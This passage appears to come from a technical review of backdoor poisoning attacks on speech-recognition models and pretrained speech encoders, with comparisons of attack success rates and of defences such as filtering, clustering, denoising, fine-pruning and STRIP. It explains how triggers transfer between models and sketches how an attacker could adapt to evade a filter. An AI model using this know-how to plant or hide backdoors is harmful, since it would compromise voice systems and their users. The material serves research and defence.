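### Feature collisions on an unfamiliar network

Huang and colleagues tested whether DRL-CLBA transfers to a different architecture. They trained the reinforcement learning program with ERes2Net or EAT-S as the surrogate, then used the resulting recordings to poison a ResNet-50, a larger relative of the ResNet in FlowMur's tests. On Speech Commands, the success rate was 77–84%, compared with 88–91% when the surrogate and the victim's model had the same architecture.

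The gap of 4 to 14 points doesn't isolate the effect of transfer, because the victim model changed along with whether it matched the surrogate. The matched figures are the earlier results for ERes2Net and EAT-S, each used as both surrogate and victim (88.12% and 91.02%), but the preprint has no such result for ResNet-50. If a matched ResNet-50 attack also reached only 80%, nothing would have been lost in transfer, whereas if it reached 95%, the loss would be larger than the gap suggests. FlowMur's results for a recurrent network show that victims can differ by this much even when the surrogate matches.

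Huang and colleagues report these results in two sentences of their preprint, without a table. They don't say which surrogate produced which figure or whether they repeated the runs. They had already attacked four architectures in their main experiments, so they could have used the recordings poisoned for each architecture to attack the others and reported the results in a table like FlowMur's.

Huang and colleagues also claim that reading feature vectors instead of gradients makes it less important for the surrogate to match the victim's model. This isn't obvious, because both reinforcement learning and PGD produce a collision in the surrogate's features, which can differ from the victim's. Comparing how well recordings from both methods transfer would test the claim, but they ran the cross-model test only for their own attack.

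#### Which layer to collide in

In another test, the researchers took the anchors from intermediate layers instead of the second-to-last one. Success fell from 72% to 23% as the "feature hierarchy deepens". They conclude that the attack depends on high-level features, which are near the output. This makes sense if "deepens" means that they moved the anchors towards the input. But the word would normally mean moving towards the output, and then the figures would suggest the opposite. The researchers don't state whether the victim in this test was the same network as the surrogate.

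If they did move towards the input, a plausible mechanism is that later layers magnify small differences between two recordings' features. An exact match in an early layer would carry through to every later layer, but the attacker can make only small changes, so the match is approximate and the features can end up far apart again. A match just before the output leaves only the last layer to separate them.

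This would also favour late layers for transfer. Two accurate networks must label mostly the same recordings "stop", but they can reach those labels through entirely different computations. The closer a layer is to the output, the more its grouping of recordings is likely to resemble another network's.

### Pretrained encoders

Many developers now build speech models on a downloaded encoder such as HuBERT or WavLM, which has already learned general features from large amounts of unlabelled speech. They then train a small classifier on top. This could make transfer easier, because an attacker can download the same encoder and build a surrogate that is mostly an exact copy of the victim's model.

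If the developer also freezes the encoder, so its weights don't change during training, a collision computed on the copy will still hold in the victim's model, as in the easiest case in *Poison Frogs*. If the developer fine-tunes the whole encoder or chooses a different one, the attacker again faces the ordinary transfer problem.

Two recent studies of pretrained speech models are relevant to parts of this question, but in both the attacker has more control than a clean-label attacker would.

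#### A poisoned encoder in a clean system

The dirty-label attacks in *Where Do Backdoors Live?* use a hand-picked trigger, a typewriter click as loud as the speech. In the victim's system, a connector converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. The attacker relabels 7.5% of the training recordings as "angry" for the emotion task, or replaces the transcripts of 5% with a fixed sentence for the transcription task.

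In one test, which simulated a developer downloading a clean encoder, the encoder stayed frozen while the connector and the language model trained on poisoned data. The attack still succeeded 91.0% of the time on both emotion and transcription, compared with 93.7% and 99.2% when the encoder also trained on the poisoned data. Using a clean encoder therefore offers little protection against dirty-label poisoning. This result may not hold for clean-label poisoning, because correct labels provide a much weaker training signal for learning the click.

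The researchers also tested whether a backdoor survives when a new developer reuses a poisoned encoder. They froze the poisoned encoder and trained new versions of the other parts on clean data. The emotion backdoor still worked 63.5% of the time, but those for transcription, gender and age failed. When the reused part was a poisoned connector or language model, the emotion backdoor worked only 19.1% and 17.2% of the time, respectively, close to the one-in-six chance of randomly guessing among six emotions.

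They suggest that the emotion backdoor survived because emotion labels are ambiguous. A fearful recording could pass for an angry one, so the clean training data doesn't firmly contradict what the encoder has learned. A transcript unrelated to the speech conflicts with the clean data much more strongly. However, this result concerns the transfer of a poisoned component, and it doesn't show whether a trigger computed on one encoder works on another.

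With relabelled data, the same click succeeded 99.4% of the time on the emotion task when the system used Whisper's encoder, 97.9% with HuBERT and 74.1% with wav2vec 2.0. On the age task, it succeeded 94.2% of the time with WavLM but only 51.8% with wav2vec 2.0. Nobody had fitted the click to any of these encoders, so the differences come from the victim models. An optimized trigger might therefore succeed less often on wav2vec 2.0 than on its surrogate even if it transferred well.

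*Hidden in the Noise* (2025) found similar variation in language models that accept audio. Triggers based on speaking speed or emotion succeeded 100% of the time on every model. But when 5% of the data was poisoned, an accent trigger succeeded 79.8% of the time on MiniCPM-o and only 38–43% on Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni.

#### A backdoor for tasks the attacker doesn't know

*Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026) assumes that the attacker edits the encoder itself. The attacker downloads HuBERT or WavLM, changes the weights using about 115 hours of unlabelled speech, and publishes the result for developers to download. The attacker does not need the original pretraining data or any task labels, and the developer's data stays clean.

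The attack trains the encoder to produce a fixed vector at its fourth transformer layer whenever a siren is playing, whatever the speaker says, and to keep producing useful features otherwise. A classifier trained on top of the encoder works normally until the siren sounds, and then it loses most of the information it needs. The attacker can't choose which wrong answer the classifier gives, because they don't know what the possible answers will be.

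| HuBERT encoder | Keyword spotting, no siren | Keyword spotting, siren | Intent classification, no siren | Intent classification, siren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.7% | 93.3% | 98.1% | 95.5% |
| Backdoored | 94.3% | 28.0% | 98.2% | 6.6% |

These figures are accuracies, so a low number in the siren columns means the attack worked. In the first row, which is the control missing from FlowMur, the siren alone lowered the original encoder's accuracy by less than three points. The backdoor also worked on seven other tasks, including speaker identification and translation, but extensive fine-tuning of the whole model weakened it on the one task where the researchers tried this.

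One backdoored encoder therefore affected many classifiers that the attacker had never seen, but they all used the attacker's own weights. Yun and colleagues backdoored WavLM separately, so they didn't test whether an attack computed on HuBERT would work on WavLM.

#### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have computed a clean-label trigger or collision on one pretrained speech encoder and tested it on a victim model built on another. A researcher could do this fairly simply by computing a trigger on HuBERT with a small keyword classifier, mixing it into correctly labelled recordings of one word, and training victim models built on HuBERT, WavLM, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. Each victim would need an unpoisoned version as a control, and a version poisoned with a trigger computed on its own encoder to show whether a low success rate comes from poor transfer or from a victim that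 is hard to backdoor. Training the victims once with frozen encoders and once with every layer trainable would show whether the attacker benefits from having an exact copy of the victim's encoder.

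## Which defences stop these attacks?

No published defence has stopped every attack described so far. In the strongest result, a Johns Hopkins experiment on spoken language understanding, removing suspicious recordings before training cut the attack success rate from 99.8% to 1.1%, though the attacker didn't know about the filter. The FlowMur and DRL-CLBA attacks evaded most of the defences their designers tested.

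A developer can screen the recordings before training, clean the audio, repair the trained model, or check each command as it arrives. A company that buys a finished model can't screen the training data, and a customer who sends recordings to an online service can do little more than check the inputs. Some defences combine several steps. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) describes a speaker-recognition defence that separates clean from poisoned samples, fine-tunes a pruned model on the clean ones, and applies speech enhancement to the rest.

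### What optimization leaves behind

Checking each recording's label against the word a listener hears doesn't catch clean-label poisoning, because a poisoned clip labelled "stop" does contain the word "stop". The defender has to look for something other than a wrong label.

Each attack leaves a different trace. The Johns Hopkins recordings contain computed noise as well as a car horn. FlowMur puts the same faint noise into many recordings of one word. DRL-CLBA leaves no trigger in the training data, but it moves the feature vectors of one word's recordings towards those of another word.

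Li Xinyuan and colleagues mention image defences that look for such traces. One compares each example with its nearest neighbours in feature space. This check might find DRL-CLBA's poison, because a "stop" recording whose neighbours are mostly "go" would look suspicious, but only if the collision also holds in the defender's network. Another drops examples from sparse regions of gradient space, because effective poisons tend to move away from their original class in that space.

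### Screening recordings before training

The Johns Hopkins filter is designed to detect computed noise. Li Xinyuan and colleagues trained a network on VoxCeleb2, a large collection of celebrity speech, to recognize eight kinds of adversarial attack. On that collection, it reportedly distinguished altered from clean recordings with 98% accuracy. They then used it to filter the poisoned Fluent Speech Commands training set, which was not part of the network's own training data. They also tested a denoiser and a "perfect" filter that removes exactly the poisoned recordings. All the attacks used the hardest recordings, and the percentages in the first column are shares of the *deactivate* recordings.

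| Share poisoned | No defence | Denoiser | Filter | Perfect filter | Filter's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79.5% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.775 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 82.1% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.678 |
| 20% | 99.7% | 87.3% | 23.7% | 5.0% | 0.662 |
| 50% | 100% | 58.5% | 17.0% | 4.5% | 0.700 |

AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the detector gives a random poisoned recording a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, so 0.678 is poor. Yet at 10% poisoning the filter did as well as a perfect one. That result is unlikely to be luck, since the lowest success rate in ten undefended runs at that poisoning rate was 87.9%.

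The filter can miss many poisoned recordings and still work because a clean-label attack needs a lot of them. At 10% poisoning, a filter that removes 80% of an estimated 450 poisoned recordings leaves 90, or 2% of the original class. With randomly chosen recordings, the undefended attack had no measurable effect at 2%. The remaining 90 would probably work better than a random 90, because they come from the hardest tenth of the class, but worse than the hardest 90. At 20% and 50% poisoning, a filter that misses the same proportion leaves two and five times as many, which may be why the attack still partly worked.

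Removing most of the poisoned recordings could mean discarding many clean ones. An AUC of 0.678 limits the gap between the share of poisoned recordings removed and the share of clean ones removed to 36 percentage points (2 × 0.678 − 1), provided that a higher score always means a recording is more likely to be poisoned. Removing 80% of the poisoned recordings would then mean discarding at least 44% of the clean ones. Li Xinyuan and colleagues don't report how many clean recordings they discarded.

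#### Clustering without labels

Dirty-label poisoning is harder to filter out because a few remaining poisoned recordings can be enough for the attack to work. Several of the same researchers showed this in an earlier study, *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2023). They relabelled about 5,400 Speech Commands recordings containing a clap. When they removed all but a few dozen of these, the attack success rate still rose sharply.

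One defence trains a network called DINO to represent recordings without using their labels. It then sorts the representations into 1,000 clusters and discards any recording whose label is in the minority in its cluster. To reduce the loss of clean data, it clusters a second time after a projection that separates the classes better. The defence removed 99.72% of the poisoned recordings and 5.5% of the clean ones, reducing the attack success rate from 99.75% to 0.25%.

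The defence removed only 0.02% of the poison when the clap was five times as loud. The clap probably dominated those recordings, so they formed their own clusters, in which most recordings had the false label.

Thebaud and colleagues tested only dirty-label attacks with everyday sounds such as claps, whistles and barks, so their results don't cover clean-label poison or optimized triggers. Their filter is essentially an automatic label check, so it should miss most clean-label poison. A poisoned "stop" recording would be clustered with other "stop" recordings, and its label would match the majority. The filter might remove some of the unclear recordings that the ranked Johns Hopkins attack tends to poison, if they are clustered with other words.

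#### A missing result for DRL-CLBA

Another screening method, spectral signatures, uses the internal representations of a model trained on the poisoned data. It scores each recording along their main direction of variation and removes the outliers. The abstract of DRL-CLBA claims "strong resistance" to this defence, but the preprint contains no such result. Huang and colleagues say they tested four defences and name three, including spectral signatures, but the results they report are for fine-tuning, pruning and STRIP.

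The omission matters because their plot of the model's features shows the poisoned recordings in a distinct cluster, slightly offset from the ordinary target-class recordings. A spectral method might detect that separation but still fail to stop the attack. When the trigger was a clap, Thebaud and colleagues found that spectral signatures removed 70% of the poison and 43% of the clean data, yet the attack still succeeded 99.51% of the time.

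### Cleaning the audio

The Johns Hopkins denoiser keeps every recording and tries to remove the computed noise. Li Xinyuan and colleagues took it from an earlier defence for speech recognizers, whose designers had trained it on audiobook recordings, and ran it on all the training data. The attack's 82.1% success rate at 10% poisoning came from a single run, which made the denoiser look much weaker than it was. Over ten random seeds, the attack's success rate averaged 46.9%, about half the 93.5% without a defence. The 4.7% success rate at 5% poisoning may overstate the denoiser's effect just as much.

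Li Xinyuan and colleagues think the denoiser did worse than the filter because it leaves the car horn in the recording, while the filter removes the whole file. The two-feature classifier suggests that this matters when the original recording is unclear. In that classifier, the horn's weight is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the remaining evidence for the correct word. Perfect denoising would restore *r* to its original value. In a clear recording that value is 1, so the horn would get no weight and the attack would fail. But the attacker chose recordings in which *r* was low to begin with, so the horn would keep some weight even after the noise was removed.

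Adding the horn to the same hard recordings without any computed noise would show how often the attack would still succeed against an ideal denoiser, but Li Xinyuan and colleagues don't report that test. They suggest a denoiser that also removes natural noises, which might remove the horn too.

FlowMur's trigger is computed noise, so a denoiser of this kind could remove it too. Lan and colleagues didn't test one, but they tried a cruder method that deletes some of a recording's readings, assuming that ordinary speech survives a slight loss of quality better than a trigger does. FlowMur's success fell as they deleted more readings, though more slowly than the whistle attacks' success did. Deleting enough to stop FlowMur also substantially reduced the model's accuracy on recordings without a trigger.

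Lan and colleagues also propose passing recordings through a neural vocoder, a network that generates a speech waveform from features such as MFCCs. Vocoders learn from real speech, so they expect one to leave out a meaningless noise. This is untested, and a vocoder that works from MFCCs might preserve the trigger's effect, because FlowMur computes the trigger so that its MFCCs make a model output "stop".

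### Repairing a trained model

Fine-pruning removes the neurons that respond least to clean recordings, because some of them may respond only to the trigger. When Lan and colleagues pruned models containing a whistle backdoor, the attack weakened before accuracy on clean recordings fell. When they pruned more than half the neurons in a model with a FlowMur backdoor, accuracy on clean recordings began to fall while the trigger still worked.

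Huang and colleagues found that pruning reduced DRL-CLBA's success and the model's benign accuracy together. They give the pruning rates as 0.1% to 0.9%, but probably mean 10% to 90%, since removing less than 1% of a network is unlikely to ruin it.

Huang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which continues training on clean recordings to try to make the model forget the trigger. After 40 passes, DRL-CLBA still succeeded about 60% of the time on one network and more than 65% on another, down from 91% and 93%. Benign accuracy stayed above 92%. They call this strong resilience, but much simpler attacks can survive fine-tuning too. In *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Zhou, Lin and Liu, 2025), an ultrasonic trigger still succeeded 100% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, and two other hand-designed triggers succeeded 99.38% and 72.19%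 of the time.

Zhou and colleagues improve on ordinary fine-tuning by minimizing

*L*(*θ*) + *λ* ‖∇<sub>*θ*</sub> *L*(*θ*)‖

The first term is the usual loss on clean recordings. The second penalizes large gradients with respect to the model's weights because, in the backdoored models studied, neurons that contributed to the backdoor tended to have larger gradients on clean inputs than neurons that served only the ordinary task. *λ* sets the size of the penalty. The defender needs a trusted set of clean recordings, equal in size to 5% of the training data in the main tests.

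The seven attacks used to test the method include FlowMur, which has an optimized, clean-label trigger. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then benign accuracy, on Speech Commands.

| Victim's model | No defence | Fine-pruning | Gradient-norm fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 10 words | 62.59% / 93.85% | 86.23% / 29.63% | 20.10% / 91.30% |
| LSTM, 10 words | 75.60% / 92.38% | 34.30% / 62.20% | 33.10% / 86.46% |
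| ResNet, 30 words | 41.31% / 87.87% | 51.40% / 30.30% | 42.40% / 87.94% |
| LSTM, 30 words | 46.93% / 91.05% | 4.18% / 66.53% | 2.72% / 82.16% |

The new method worked well in one case, although the model lost nine points of benign accuracy. It worked partly in two others and failed on the ResNet with 30 words. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe it as effective against all the attacks. Fine-pruning damaged every model so badly that the attack success rates measured afterwards mean little, because a network with 30% accuracy may give the target answer to many recordings with or without a trigger.

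It is unclear why one model didn't improve. FlowMur's trigger may also fool unpoisoned models, in which case no repair would remove its whole effect. Zhou and colleagues don't test the trigger on an unpoisoned model either.

The column without a defence may be the most informative, because it shows how FlowMur performed when a different team ran it. Its success rate was between 41% and 76%, far below the 99.83% in the original paper. Zhou and colleagues set the poisoning rate to 10%, presumably of the target class rather than the whole training set, since none of the 30 words makes up a tenth of the set. Lan and colleagues reported success above 80% even at low poisoning rates. Differences in the networks or the trigger settings might explain the gap, but FlowMur may also be less reliable at low poisoning rates than its designers found.

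### Checking commands as they arrive

STRIP mixes an incoming command with several other recordings and looks at how much the model's answers change. A strong trigger keeps producing the target answer, whereas an ordinary word gets lost in the mixture. STRIP measures this as entropy, averaged over *N* mixtures:

*H* = −(1/*N*) ∑<sub>*n*</sub> ∑<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*n,i*</sub> log₂ *p*<sub>*n,i*</sub>

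Here *p*<sub>*n,i*</sub> is the probability that the model gives to word *i* for mixture *n*. With ten words, the entropy is 3.3 bits if the model gives every word the same probability, and about 0.1 bits if it gives one word a probability of 99%. A command with unusually low entropy is suspicious.

Lan and colleagues found that STRIP could detect the whistle triggers but not FlowMur, whose triggered commands had entropies that overlapped with those of clean commands. They explain that FlowMur's trigger is faint and often coincides with the spoken part of the clip, so mixing in another recording disrupts it. When the trigger is 30 dB quieter than the command, a recording mixed in at the command's volume has a thousand times the trigger's power. Huang and colleagues found a similar overlap for DRL-CLBA, whose hidden trigger differs from one recording to the next.

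Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, adapt STRIP to audio by setting the volume of the added sound relative to the command. Making the added sound quieter might let FlowMur's trigger survive, but ordinary words would survive too, and STRIP only works if they are drowned out. Their defence then tries to remove the trigger from suspicious commands by dividing the sound into small cells of time and frequency and training a network to blank out those where the trigger is stronger than the speech. Xin and Lv assume that triggers and speech mostly occupy different frequencies. There is less reason to expect this of FlowMur's trigger, which at 30 dB would rarely be stronger than the speech except in pauses and quiet frequency bands.

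Beatrix compares the model's internal representations of clean and triggered inputs, using matrices that record which features occur together. It detected FlowMur on the Persian football terms but not on Speech Commands. Lan and colleagues consider it the most promising of the four defences they tried because it doesn't depend on one fixed trigger. However, the defender needs access to the model and some clean recordings.

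*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer detector that needs only the model's final answers. It treats a command as suspicious if the answer stays the same after a change that destroys the command's meaning, as in STRIP, or if the answer changes after one that preserves it. The second test might detect FlowMur's trigger, because the fragility that hides the trigger from STRIP could also let a meaning-preserving change disrupt it and alter the answer.

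Wang and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.979 over seven attacks. At the threshold where the false-alarm and missed-trigger rates are equal, both average 4.54%, so the detector would flag about 45 of every 1,000 ordinary commands. That would be a nuisance in a home. The averages can also hide a failure on one attack.

### What these tests can show

Most tests of defences against FlowMur and DRL-CLBA come from the papers that introduced the attacks. Researchers testing their own attack have a reason to show that defences fail and little reason to adjust a defence until it works. A failure in these tests shows that one version of the defence, with one set of settings, didn't stop one version of the attack. Lan and colleagues presumably tested FlowMur at their default of poisoning 70% of the target class, and a defence that fails at that rate might work at 10%. Their report that Beatrix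 detected FlowMur on the Persian set is more convincing, because it counts against their own attack.

A defence that succeeds against an attacker who doesn't expect it has the opposite weakness. Li Xinyuan and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker knew about neither the filter nor the denoiser. An attacker who expected a filter could train a substitute for it, *D*, and minimize

*L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *activate*) + *μ* *D*(*x* + *δ*)

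so that the altered recording both resembles "activate" and gets a low suspicion score. This needs no new technique, since projected gradient descent can handle both terms. The extra requirement would probably weaken the distortion, and the attacker might have to poison more recordings to compensate. Until someone measures that trade-off, the 1.1% shows how well the filter works against an attacker who ignores it.

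### What a data curator can do

Some precautions don't depend on recognizing a particular trigger. A curator can keep the original files, record who contributed each one, and publish checksums (short codes that change whenever a file does). A developer could then notice if someone had republished the dataset with altered recordings, which is how FlowMur's attacker would distribute the poison. Checksums don't help if a contributor altered the recordings before uploading them.

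Contributor records can also make a weak detector more useful. Suppose a filter flags 60% of poisoned recordings and 30% of clean ones, which is too inaccurate for judging single files. It would flag about 30 of an attacker's 50 poisoned recordings and about 15 of an honest contributor's 50 clean ones. If the filter's errors were independent, chance alone would rarely produce that gap. But one bad microphone could cause errors across all of a person's recordings, so the curator should listen to them before excluding anyone.

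Limiting how many recordings each contributor can submit forces an attacker to control or imitate more people. If each person may submit five recordings of a word, as in Warden's collection, poisoning 70 recordings takes 14 accounts and poisoning 230 takes 46. Without a limit, as in Neyshekar, a single account could be enough. A limit achieves little, though, if anyone can open many accounts.

A curator can also rank recordings by difficulty, as the ranked Johns Hopkins attack does, and listen to the hardest ones first. The ranking model shouldn't have trained on the recordings it ranks, because it might have learned to classify the poisoned ones by their trigger. The curator could divide the contributors into groups and rank each group's recordings with a model trained on the other groups. The hardest 2% of the *deactivate* recordings would be about 90 files, and a car horn at 20 dB should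 be audible in any poisoned ones. Deleting all 90 without listening would be a mistake, since many hard recordings probably come from people with less common accents or noisy homes.

This ranking would probably miss FlowMur, whose trigger makes a "stop" recording easier to recognize as "stop". A curator could instead search each word's recordings for a noise that many of them share. At FlowMur's default setting, about 1,600 recordings would contain the same noise.
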